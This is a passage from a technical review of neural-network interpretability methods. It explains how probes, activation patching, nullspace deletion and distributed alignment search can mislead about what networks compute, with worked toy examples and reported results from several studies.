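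Ravichander and colleagues found the same effect with English sentences. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. On one network, a probe distinguished past from present tense with 82.8% accuracy. When that network was instead trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, the probe's accuracy was 82.9%. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, both accuracies fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for chance.

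*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews proposed controls for probes. In one, Hewitt and Liang give the probe random labels, which it can fit only by memorising, and subtract its score on these from its score on the real labels. This control catches a probe that has learned the property by itself instead of reading it from the network. It would not help with the letter c, because the state does contain that information.

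### One digit of a number in any base

A quantity from the formula for the correct answer seems a more plausible candidate than a random letter. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Ishita Darade and Sushrut Thorat tested several such quantities on the digit task from the first section. Their transformers have to compute ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B, the digit at position D (counted from 0 at the right) of N written in base B.

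With N = 345, B = 10 and D = 1, N/B^D is 34.5. Rounding down gives 34, and dividing 34 by 10 leaves a remainder of 4. Based on the formula, a network might compute B^D, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B.

The number N ranged from 0 to 999 and the base B from 2 to 30. Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer transformers from different random seeds and tested them on combinations of number and base held out of training, but each number and each base occurred in training in other combinations. Average accuracy was 99.83%.

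Linear probes found the expected quantities in roughly the expected order. Most were easiest to read at the position of the token for D, and the states at that position across the layers are called the "digit stream" from here on. Probes read B^D from the digit stream with an R² of 1.00 at layer 0, the first layer, and the quotient with an R² of 0.96 at layer 2. They read the final answer best at the output positions, with an R² of 0.94 at the last layer. A linear regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached an R² of only 0.50 for the quotient, so the quotient is much easier to read from the network's states than from the inputs.

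The quotient was already partly decodable in the untrained network. Training closed at most a third of the gap between its initial R² and a perfect score, compared with up to 98% for B^D and 89% for the answer. The probes also covered only ten of the 29 bases, which may have made B^D and the quotient easier to fit.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions take from the digit stream, first by blocking their attention to it in some layers. Blocking layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%. Blocking layers 2 to 9 reduced it to 91%, and also blocking layer 1 reduced it to 35%. The network therefore relies mostly on what the output positions read in the early layers, before the quotient is most decodable. This is evidence against the output positions taking the quotient from the digit stream, but it is not decisive, because probes could already decode the quotient well in the early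 layers.

In the decisive experiment, Darade and Thorat patched every layer, replacing the keys and values that the output positions read from the digit stream with those from a donor input. They left the stream itself unchanged. Each donor differed from the base input in only one of N, B and D, and had a different answer. The next table uses an invented base input, N = 345, B = 10 and D = 1, whose answer is 4. It compares the results expected if the stream passes on the rounded quotient with those expected if it passes on only D. The last column gives the actual results over all the pairs tested.

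| Change in the donor | Donor's own answer | Output if the stream passes on the quotient | Output if it passes on only D | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 678 | 7 | 7 (from 67) | 4 | Base's answer in 100% of cases |
| B = 7 | 0 | 9 (from 49) | 4 | Base's answer in 100% of cases |
| D = 2 | 3 | 3 (from 3) | 3 | Donor's answer in 99.84% of cases |

The first two rows can separate the two accounts, but the last row can't, because changing D also changes the quotient. If the output positions had received the quotient, a donor with a different N or B would have changed the answer, but such donors changed it in 0% of cases. The second row is also evidence against B^D, which depends on B and which the probes had decoded perfectly. The output positions therefore take D from the digit stream.

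A probe can read the quotient from the digit stream, but the stream doesn't pass it on, so the quotient is therefore not an encoded variable of that stream. The quotient couldn't have reached the answer another way either. D comes last in the test prompts, and each position in these transformers can read only from itself and earlier positions, so only the output positions can read the digit stream. The patch replaced keys and values together, so it doesn't show whether D arrives as copied content or by changing how much the output positions attend to that token.

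Patching layer 1 alone, with donors that differed in D, produced the donor's answer in 67.6% of cases and kept the base's answer in 25.1%. The rate of donor answers ranged from 43% to 81% across the three networks. The information about D evidently spreads over several layers, which is why the full patch was needed.

Darade and Thorat also searched for small sets of attention connections that could do the task alone. The sets they found contained about a fifth of the candidate connections, counted layer by layer, and still gave 93.4% accuracy. In these sets, N, B and D reach the output positions mostly by separate routes. Of the 18 routes found in any of the three networks, 17 appeared in all three.

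*Represented Is Not Computed* limits its claim to the routes that Darade and Thorat tested. On those routes, the quotient N/B^D is decodable, but the network does not use it to form its answer. They did not work out how the output positions combine N, B and D, and the network may well compute a quotient there. They also note that their search finds a sufficient circuit, which need not be the only one.

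### Decodable without effect, and the reverse

The base-digit probes gave a false positive, but probes can also miss a state that matters. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found both kinds of error in one vision transformer, a model that cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the classifier computes its answer from that token. Huang and Chang fine-tuned a pretrained 12-layer model to count up to ten black shapes on a grid, until it made no errors on the test images.

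In one experiment, the base image contained a single object, and the donor image contained the same object in the same place plus a second one elsewhere. Huang and Chang patched only the token at the position of the shared object. Although both images look the same there, patching in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1. By those layers, the object tokens must have contained information about the rest of the image, yet probes recovered the total count from them only weakly.

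The pattern reversed in the final layers, where probes read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy but patching those tokens had no effect. Similarly, probes read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

The architecture partly explains this, because nothing reads the object tokens after the last layer, so their contents at that point cannot affect the output. The explanation is less clear for the CLS token in the middle layers, where Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information from the object tokens. If so, a count patched into CLS from a donor image could be outweighed by what the base image's own tokens add later. A patch that has no effect there would not prove that the count stored in CLS has no effect in a normal run.

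The weak probe results for the middle layers may be partly correct. In an image reduced from three objects to one, patching in the remaining object's token from the full image raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. The object tokens mediate the count but don't seem to hold its exact value. The probes were also trained on only about 750 images, which may have lowered their accuracy. Huang and Chang used a single trained model and 20 image pairs, and they call their explanation preliminary.

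### Deleting what the probe found

A common alternative to patching, which needs suitable donors, is to delete the direction that a probe has found for a variable and see whether accuracy on the task drops, as in the bracket-sequence experiments. Researchers usually take a large drop as evidence that the model needs the variable, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion often leaves the variable in place.

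Jiang's example has only two coordinates. Suppose a state stores a binary variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe happens to use the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate without any loss. What happens to the task depends on which copy the rest of the network reads:

| Copy that the network reads | Task accuracy after the deletion | New probe |
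|---|---|---|
| First | Collapses | Reads y perfectly |
| Second | Unchanged | Reads y perfectly |

In both cases y is still available and the network still depends on it, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the network could do without y.

Jiang trained small networks to track one of three things along a sequence: whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (parity), the combined effect of a series of reorderings of three objects, or how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang trained five architectures, only one of them a transformer, on each task with four random seeds, giving 60 networks. After Jiang deleted one direction, a newly fitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60.

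Ravichander and colleagues had encountered a related problem in 2020. They trained their string-matching network to keep a second classifier from detecting the letter c, and that classifier's accuracy fell to roughly chance. But a newly trained probe still detected the letter with at least 94.5% accuracy.

Iterative nullspace projection removes more. The researcher fits a probe, deletes its direction, fits a new probe to what is left, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. All the deleted directions together form a subspace, which the researcher then removes while the model runs. Elazar and colleagues had already combined this procedure with a test of the model's behaviour, under the name amnesic probing. Jiang adds a comparison with random subspaces of the same size, since deleting many arbitrary directions can do damage by itself. The result is a relative drop:

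relative drop = (normal accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (normal accuracy − chance)

A drop of 1 means the model does no better than guessing. The next table gives Jiang's results for the small transformer, whose states have 128 dimensions, and for two pretrained models with 768 dimensions, which Jiang fine-tuned on the tasks. One of the two, Mamba-130M, is a state-space model, not a transformer.

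| Model and task | Directions deleted (average) | Relative drop | Relative drop, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, parity | 96 | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Small transformer, reorderings | 96 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Small transformer, brackets | 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Small transformer, brackets | 100 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-160M, parity | 140 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 255 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
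| Pythia-160M, brackets | 256 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

For parity and reorderings, deleting the whole subspace suggests that the networks use the variable, whereas deleting a single direction might have led a researcher to conclude that they don't. Deleting one direction from the small networks had reduced accuracy by less than 5% on these tasks. For parity, deleting the whole subspace reduced the two pretrained models' relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while deleting random subspaces reduced it by less than 0.03. The comparison is less clear for the bracket task, because deleting any large part of the layer does considerable damage.

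Even so, the deletion was incomplete in most of the pretrained models. Probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 fine-tuned models, so Jiang treats their drops as lower limits. Results also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

Several of these large drops are also less informative than they look. For parity and reorderings, Jiang removed the subspace at the small transformer's last layer, where the probe reads the answer itself and only normalisation and the output layer follow. If no linear probe can read the answer at that point, the output layer will usually fail too. A large drop then confirms that the network reads its answer from its last layer, but it is little evidence about intermediate variables. The bracket result with 32 directions is better evidence because Jiang obtained it at the first layer, with three more layers after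 it.

One small Mamba network was an exception even to this pattern. After Jiang deleted 23 directions, a new probe recovered parity with only 51.4% accuracy, but the network still solved the task. The parity must have survived in some form that a linear probe misses, which is possible because iterative nullspace projection guarantees at most that linear probes fail.

It also can't separate a variable from others that correlate with it, as in the lookup example with fixed records. In the base-digit network, a larger D means a smaller quotient, so erasing the quotient from the digit stream would probably also erase much of the information about D. The patches with a different N or B avoid this problem because they change the quotient without changing D.

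### A count that no state carries forward

All these methods require the researcher to choose a variable in advance, which Belinkov lists as a limitation of probing. An obvious choice can be wrong for a given architecture. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained networks to match a number of tokens. The input shows between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens and then a signal, and the network must then produce the same number of response tokens and stop. The natural solution seems to be a counter that goes up during the demonstration and down during the response.

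Recurrent networks that saw different tokens in the two phases learned roughly this solution. Two-layer transformers did not, and Grant and colleagues show that they could not have. Suppose each position had to take the count from the position before it and add its own update. In any layer, a position can read only what earlier positions contained after the previous layer, so each successive update needs another layer. Counting through 20 tokens this way would take about 20 layers.

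To confirm this, Grant and colleagues replaced the entire state at the latest position in a base sequence, after the first layer, with a state from a donor sequence. If that state carried the count forward, the network should have continued as it would have in the donor sequence. Instead, it continued as in the base sequence in 96.4% of cases. For networks trained on inputs that also contained filler tokens, the figure was 94.9%.

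The transformers instead work out the count anew at each step from all the tokens so far, much as the compiled frac_prevs model computes its fraction. Grant and colleagues explain how one attention layer can do this if it has no information about position. When the network is at a response token, the attention output is

h = Σᵢ s(i) v(i) / Σᵢ s(i)

where s(i) is the exponential of the attention score for token i, and v(i) is that token's value vector. Without position information, all demonstration tokens contribute the same amount, and so do all response tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every s(i) is 1 and that the value is +1 for a demonstration token and −1 for a response token. After three demonstration tokens and two responses, the output is 1/5. After a third response it is 0, and the network can stop.

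If this account is correct, adding one more response token's contribution to both sums should make the network stop one step earlier, and adding a demonstration token's contribution should make it stop one step later. In a one-layer network trained on a simplified version of the task, these changes moved the stopping point as predicted every time.

A probe might still read the correct count from the state at each position, since the network may have just computed it there. Someone who concluded that the transformer keeps a running counter would be wrong about how the network uses the count, even though the state does contain it.

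The results were less clear for the two-layer transformers, which do have position information. Grant and colleagues used DAS to test the hypothesis that each token contributes its own +1 or −1. The IIA was 80.0% with ordinary training and 93.5% when training included filler tokens, so that position no longer determined the count. They infer from the difference that the ordinarily trained networks partly rely on position instead of adding up tokens.

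Even in the recurrent networks, which do carry a count, correlation was a poor guide to where the count was stored. In one LSTM with 20 neurons, two neurons visibly followed the count. Swapping the values of both between sequences changed the network's behaviour as a change of count should in only 39.9% of cases, compared with 82.6% for swapping along a single learned direction, which could involve all 20 neurons.

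## Learned subspaces tested against known variables

The LSTM's count was easier to swap along a learned direction than in the two neurons that visibly tracked it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a common method for learning such directions. Its results can be hard to interpret because training may find a patch that works even where the network does not use the patched direction.

### Learning a rotation

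Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS for variables that span many neurons. The researcher writes a program, picks one of its variables, V, and picks the state s in which the network might hold V. The researcher also decides how many dimensions, k, the variable may take up. DAS then learns a rotation R, which describes the same state in new coordinates. Training repeats four steps over many pairs of base and donor:

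1. Rotate both states, which gives R s(base) and R s(donor).
2. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base state with the donor's.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its run on the base input.
4. Run the program on the base input with V set to its donor value, measure how far the network's output is from the program's, and adjust R to reduce the difference.

If the columns of P are the k chosen directions in the original coordinates, the first three steps amount to

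s′ = s(base) + P Pᵀ (s(donor) − s(base))

The state takes its donor value along the chosen directions and keeps its base value along all others. The measure in step 4 is usually cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives a high probability to the program's answer. IIT uses the same kind of loss to train a network's weights, whereas DAS keeps the weights fixed and trains only the rotation.

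Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small linear network that computes whether two inputs are both true, with 1 for True and 0 for False:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂,  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,  output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means True, and the network gets all four inputs right. If h₁ holds x₁, then replacing h₁ in the base (False, True) with its value from the donor (True, True) should give True. But the donor's h₁ is 0.60 and the base's h₂ is 0.94, so the output is −0.26, or False. The network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the state back by 20 degrees, its coordinates are x₁ and x₂, and swapping the first one gives an output of 0.08, or True. The network therefore holds x₁ in a combination of the two neurons.

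The main experiment used a three-layer feed-forward network that had learned to distinguish inputs where both pairs of objects match, or neither does, from inputs where only one pair matches. Three programs give the correct answer on every input but use different intermediate variables. This table gives the IIA that DAS reached for each program with the largest subspaces tried in a network with 16 neurons per layer. Chance is about 0.5.

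| Variables in the program | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the left pair matches, and whether the right pair does | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

These scores may be somewhat optimistic because DAS trained the rotation on the same pairs. Still, they distinguish programs that can't be told apart by their answers. For the two-variable program, a search through groups of whole neurons in layer 1 reached an IIA of only 0.60.

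Geiger and colleagues tested whether the subspace for "the left pair matches" encodes that relation or only the objects' identities, from which later layers could compute it. They trained a second rotation inside the subspace to find the first object's identity, but it scored only 0.51, so the network appears to encode the relation itself.

The same check overturned a claim about what BERT represents. Geiger and colleagues had fine-tuned the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". At layer 9, DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for the variable "the first word entails the second". But a second rotation split this subspace into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The researchers concluded that the state holds the two words and not the relation between them.

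### A patch through a dormant direction

In BERT, the subspace at least contained information from which the network could compute the hypothesised variable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a patch that works through a direction that carries nothing in normal runs. Their toy network takes a number x, writes it into three hidden units along (1, 0, 1), and reads its output along (0, 2, 1):

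state = (x, 0, x),  output = 0 · x + 2 · 0 + 1 · x = x

The first unit varies with the input, but nothing reads it. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 in normal runs although the output would respond if it changed. Only the third unit carries x to the output. With x = 0 as the base and x = 1 as the donor, patching has these effects:

| Patched part | State after the patch | Output |
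|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second unit | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Third unit | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) | (0.50, 0.63, 0.82) | 2.08 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0) works as well as patching the third unit, although neither the first nor the second unit carries the signal. The base and the donor differ along this direction because their first units differ. Moving the state along it also moves the second unit away from 0, which changes the output. An IIA based on the output would therefore not distinguish this direction from the third unit.

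The direction in the last row is the best one possible. Write Δ = (1, 0, 1) for the change of state and r = (0, 2, 1) for the weights that read it. Patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by (r · d)(d · Δ). This is largest halfway between r and Δ, where it equals

½ (r · Δ + |r| |Δ|) = ½ (1 + √5 · √2) = (1 + √10)/2 ≈ 2.08

A search for the direction with the largest effect would therefore miss the unit that carries x and select a direction that moves the output twice as far as the whole state does.

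Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. Earlier researchers had found that some attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads use this position in their queries as a routing signal to attend to the other name, which they copy.

They used DAS to find two directions for the position, one in the hidden neurons of layer 8's MLP and the other in the residual stream just after that layer. The donors had the two names in the opposite order. The next table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference disappears on average, and above that the model prefers the wrong name.

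| Location | Patching the whole state | Patching the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons of layer 8's MLP | −8% | 46.7% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% |

The earlier analysis had found no significant role for this MLP, and patching all of it slightly strengthened the preference for the correct answer. But patching a single direction within it removed almost half of that preference. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its hidden space has no effect on its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the DAS direction that lies in this space, the direction's effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. Patching only the removed part had no effect. Most of the original effect came from combining the two parts, as in the toy network.

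They think the residual-stream direction is faithful to the model's computation and that residual-stream subspaces are less prone to the problem. They also consider whether the MLP result could mean that the layer holds the position along two directions whose effects normally cancel. They find this implausible because, given their results, nearly every MLP between two components that communicate a variable would then need such a pair.

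In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that such directions need not be illusions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports their argument that the effects may be artefacts of how researchers evaluate the patches, and that calling them illusions depends on a particular definition of causality. Tanyel and Ayvaz add that Wu and colleagues would treat confirmed cases as evidence of causal structure latent in the network.

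The toy network gives the reply some support, because its three units are only one way to describe the state. We could equally use the perpendicular directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 1). In this description, (1, 1, 0) carries x to the output, (1, −1, 2) does not affect the output, and (−1, 1, 1) is dormant. The supposedly illusory direction is now faithful and the faithful one illusory, and the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either description. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network, but answer that a similar change of coordinates in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

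Both sides can agree on what the MLP patch does to the output, but they differ on whether a pathway that the network could use, but normally doesn't, is part of its mechanism. A content claim concerns what a state passes on in normal runs, so the −8% for the whole MLP is evidence against the claim that this layer supplies the name position, whatever one calls the direction.

### Effects larger than the whole state's

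Tanyel and Ayvaz use the comparison with whole-state patching as a general test. Copying the entire state involves no training, so its effect must come from the network. If copying a learned part of the state has a larger effect than copying the whole, they attribute the excess to the objective used to learn that part.

Their argument starts by splitting a state into perpendicular directions, so that the effects of patching each direction add up to the effect of patching the whole state. In the toy network, (1, 1, 0) has an effect of 1, (1, −1, 0) has an effect of −1 and the third unit has an effect of 1, which add up to the whole state's effect of 1. The best direction has an effect of 2.08, so the rest of the state must have an effect of −1.08. In general, patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state exactly when patching the rest moves the output the opposite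 way. The effects add up exactly in the toy network because that network is linear, but only approximately in a real one.

The same reasoning predicts how large the excess can become. Let θ be the angle between the change of state and the direction that the output reads. If all pairs share one such output direction, the largest effect of a single direction is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

times the whole state's effect. In the toy network θ is about 72 degrees, which again gives 2.08. In language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output, on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, the best direction would have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

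Whether DAS ends up there depends on its training loss. Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the network assigns probability 1 to the donor's answer, so minimising it keeps pushing the output towards that answer, even past the donor run's own output. Squared error against the donor run's output penalises overshoot and shortfall equally.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS trained with cross-entropy and with squared error in fourteen pretrained transformers from the GPT-2, Pythia, SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma-2 families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They trained both versions from the same starting directions on the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the total effect. Some direction could exceed that effect in 1,124 combinations of model and task, and DAS with cross-entropy exceeded it in 1,096 of them. Its median effect ranged from 1.64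 to 3.00 times the total effect across models. With squared error, the median difference from the total effect was 3%.

A second variable working against the first does not seem to explain why the whole state has a smaller effect. Some of the grammar tasks change the subject from "minister" to "senators", which changes both the noun and its number. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt these pairs so that only the number changed, cross-entropy still produced median effects of 1.20 to 2.14 times the total. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.

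An individual score above 100% may be noise. Tigges and colleagues reported a sentiment direction that scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4B at a site where the whole state scores exactly 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code, they got 114.7%, with a 95% band from 85% to 137%, which includes 100%.

### Excess effects that pass through attention

Earlier in a network, a state usually has only part of the total effect, so the whole-state effect has to be measured at each location. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it at 18,221 locations in six smaller models, where a location is one region of a sentence at one layer. At 16,489 of them, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state.

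In one example, researchers patched the state of Qwen2.5-0.5B at layer 10, on the word "cherished" in a movie review. Patching the whole state moved the answer by 9% of the total effect, and patching the DAS direction moved it by 86%. But when they kept all later attention weights as they were in the base run, the DAS direction's effect also fell to 9%, so it had worked almost entirely by changing where later heads attended.

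A learned direction can do this even when the head's attention score doesn't depend on anything that differs between base and donor. Let a be the direction of the state to which the score responds, and Δ the donor state minus the base state. Patching the whole state changes the score by a · Δ, which is 0 here. Patching along the direction halfway between a and Δ changes it by ½ |a| |Δ|. In an invented example where |a| |Δ| is 10, the score rises by 5, which is enough to raise an attention weight from 1% to 60%. The head then copies much more from that position, even though the actual difference between the inputs has no effect on its score. Tanyel and Ayvaz caution that this calculation covers only the first layer that reads the patched state, and that it predicts poorly which locations show the effect.

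Freezing the attention weights removed 58% of the amount by which the effects of DAS exceeded those of whole-state patching, summed over all locations. It preserved 90% of the summed whole-state effect, so the freeze did not simply disable the network. At 4,300 locations, patching the DAS direction had a significant effect but patching the whole state did not, even together with another region of the same layer. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect, and freezing attention removed 75% of their sum.

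A direction trained to carry a variable's content may get much of its score from changing where later attention heads attend. A researcher could then report that the state holds the sentiment of a review, when the patch mainly redirected those heads.

Using the total effect as the target of the squared error did not solve the problem inside the network, because most locations produce much less than the total effect. The learned effect still exceeded the whole-state effect by a median of 9% of the total effect. When the target was instead each location's whole-state effect, the learned effects were close to it. Directions computed without training the intervention, such as the difference between the average states of two classes, also gave effects close to the whole-state effect.

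However, comparing effect sizes cannot replace testing the direction itself. In the toy network, (1, 1, 0) has the same effect as the whole state, so the comparison would not flag it. In GPT-2, the comparison would flag the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated, since 140.7% exceeds 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz note both cases and say that their check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction represents the variable. Inside the networks, they also tested only single directions at the last token of each region, so they may have missed effects spread over several tokens.

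### Non-linear maps and untrained networks

A rotation is a fairly restrictive map because DAS must use the same directions for every input. Sutter and colleagues removed this restriction and proved that a sufficiently flexible map can align any program with any network that solves the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all information about the input and can lead to every possible output, and that the network has enough neurons for the program's variables.

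In the proof, the map itself encodes the program's answers. Each state identifies the whole input, so the map can give every input's state new coordinates and assign one of them to the variable V. Swapping that coordinate between two inputs usually produces a combination that no input produces. The map can be defined so that this combination corresponds to a network state that already leads to the program's answer. Every swap then succeeds, so the IIA is 100% whatever the network does with V.

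To see whether training finds such maps, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds. The identity map assigns whole neurons to variables, the linear map is the usual DAS rotation, and the non-linear map is a small reversible neural network. They tested a three-layer feed-forward network with 16 neurons per layer on the pair-matching task, and Pythia transformers with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. These networks learned their tasks from examples or text and had no planted program, so the tests compare hypotheses about unknown mechanisms.

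On the pair-matching task, the identity map generally did worst. The linear map reproduced the earlier pattern, in which the two programs based on matching pairs fit the first layer well and the third layer badly. With the non-linear map, both programs fit almost perfectly in every layer, so the results no longer showed where the network computes the matches. The fit of the program that stores the first object stayed near 50% under all three maps. This may not be evidence against that program, because further experiments suggested that the states preserve the first object's identity and that the non-linear map was too small to use it.

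With the most flexible map, the two-variable program reached an IIA of over 80% on a feed-forward network with random weights, which cannot have learned any program. Geiger and colleagues had run a similar control with ordinary DAS. A rotation could not raise the IIA in small random networks, but it could when the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the input. Restricting DAS to rotations therefore reduces, but does not remove, the risk of a high IIA for a program the network hasn't learned, and a random network of the same size is a useful baseline.

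The transformers showed the same problem. In Pythia-410M, the hypothesised variable was the order of the names. The model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect IIA at every step, including before training. Sutter and colleagues could also align the program with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. The linear map's IIA followed the model's accuracy much more closely, though it was sometimes higher.

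Some of these fits failed on new test data. The non-linear map's IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training. Testing on new data detects a map that has memorised particular names, but not a direction that pushes every input the same way. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, DAS with cross-entropy still exceeded the total effect on new sentence templates in all 13 cases they tested with two names.

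### Benchmarks with hypothesised variables

The two small linear networks above are the only cases in which researchers fixed the variable's route beforehand, by setting the weights themselves. The large benchmarks for learned subspaces use pretrained language models. Their builders know which inputs differ in, say, grammatical number and what answer swapping that variable should produce, but not whether the model has such a variable or where it would be. A high score is therefore evidence for the hypothesis and the method together, whereas in a compiled model the researcher could compare the learned direction with the compiler's label.

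CausalGym (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares seven methods on 29 grammatical tasks by how far their patches shift the odds towards the donor's answer. DAS came first, and its median score was two to three times that of whole-state patching at every model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the base and donor positions, which affects 19 of the tasks. On the other ten, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute DAS's lead to an excess effect rather than better localisation.

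CausalGym's control supports this reading. It subtracts the score a method reaches when the labels are arbitrary, which measures how much the method can achieve through training alone. After this correction, DAS outperformed whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest of nine models.

RAVEL (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests patches on attributes of entities, such as the language of a city. Its main score measures both whether a patch changes the target attribute and whether it leaves the others unchanged. If the base is Paris and the donor is Tokyo, a patch for language should make the model answer "Japanese" when asked about language, but still "Europe" when asked about the continent. Whole-state patching should fail this test because it brings in everything about Tokyo. A learned subspace that passes is selective in a way that comparing effect sizes would not reveal,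 though it could still select the attribute through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

MIB's second track, which ranks methods for locating variables, includes RAVEL's pairs. DAS did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's neurons. Sparse autoencoders learn their features by reconstructing states, without using the variable that a researcher will later look for. DAS learns its directions from the results of swaps, and the benchmark also scores methods on the results of swaps. The ranking therefore shows that DAS is better at producing the predicted outputs, but it is weaker evidence that DAS finds the directions the model uses.

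MIB scores most of its tasks by accuracy, so an excess can raise a method's score until every answer is right, after which it no longer shows. At the locations where DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole state, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median accuracy of 33% for DAS and 16% for whole-state patching. A follow-up competition to MIB in 2025 counted scores above those of DAS as progress. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a method with a higher score than DAS may locate the variable better, or may just produce a larger excess. They add that comparing the method with whole-state patching at the same site would show how much of its lead goes beyond the network's own effect.

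## Experiments that change a pointer and its content separately

A patch from a suitable donor can show whether the patched state holds content or only selects it. Comparing the patch with the whole-state patch shows only whether its effect is unusually large. In the lookup example, a donor with new records led to one answer when the patch moved the query and another when it moved the digit. Researchers have run similar tests on trained networks, including language models with tens of billions of parameters. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that patching, attribution and probing all need such controls. Each produces numbers that can look like evidence for a variable when something unrelated to it is responsible, so a test has to control for which variable changed, not just whether something did.

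### Choosing the donor

Suppose each input contains several items in numbered places and a query for one of them. The item in place i is base[i] in the base input and donor[i] in the donor input. The base query is for place p and the donor query is for place q, so the answers are base[p] and donor[q].

In this notation, the three kinds of donor from the lookup example lead to these predictions:

| Donor | Output if the state is a pointer | Output if the state is the content |
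|---|---|---|
| Same items, different place | base[q] | base[q] |
| Different items, different place | base[q] | donor[q] |
| Different items, same place | base[p] | donor[p] |

The donor in the middle row separates the two accounts, provided that base[p], base[q] and donor[q] are all different. The last row, the content control, changes only the content, so a pure pointer has the same value in both runs and patching it should have no effect.

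When the input holds only two items, a patch that merely disrupts retrieval may produce base[q], because that is the only other item. The content control also helps test for this: if patching the same state from a donor that differs only in content does not change the answer, disruption is a less likely explanation.

### Programs with chains of assignments

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a transformer from scratch on programs like this one:

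```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of z. The network has to follow the references from z to q and from q to b, which is set to 8. The real programs have 16 assignments before the query, and the chain that leads to the answer contains one to four of them. The rest form other chains, some of which branch off from the queried one. The network has 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and it answered over 99.9% of new programs correctly.

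In their main patching experiments, Wu and colleagues used a donor that differed from the base only in the number at the root of the chain, such as b = 5 instead of b = 8. They counted a patch as successful if the network then output the donor's number. They first patched the residual stream at one position and layer at a time, then the outputs of single attention heads.

In most programs, the number moved along the chain. In the example, patching had its largest effects at the 8, at the b on the second line, at the q on the third, and at the queried variable and the colon after it. Heads in layers 6 to 9 carried out most of the steps, and three heads in layer 11 moved the number to the colon. Head 3 of layer 8 took part in both the second and the third step. In programs with four assignments in the chain, patching no longer located the number after the second assignment, although the network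 still answered correctly. The number may have travelled through several positions at once, which patching one position at a time could miss.

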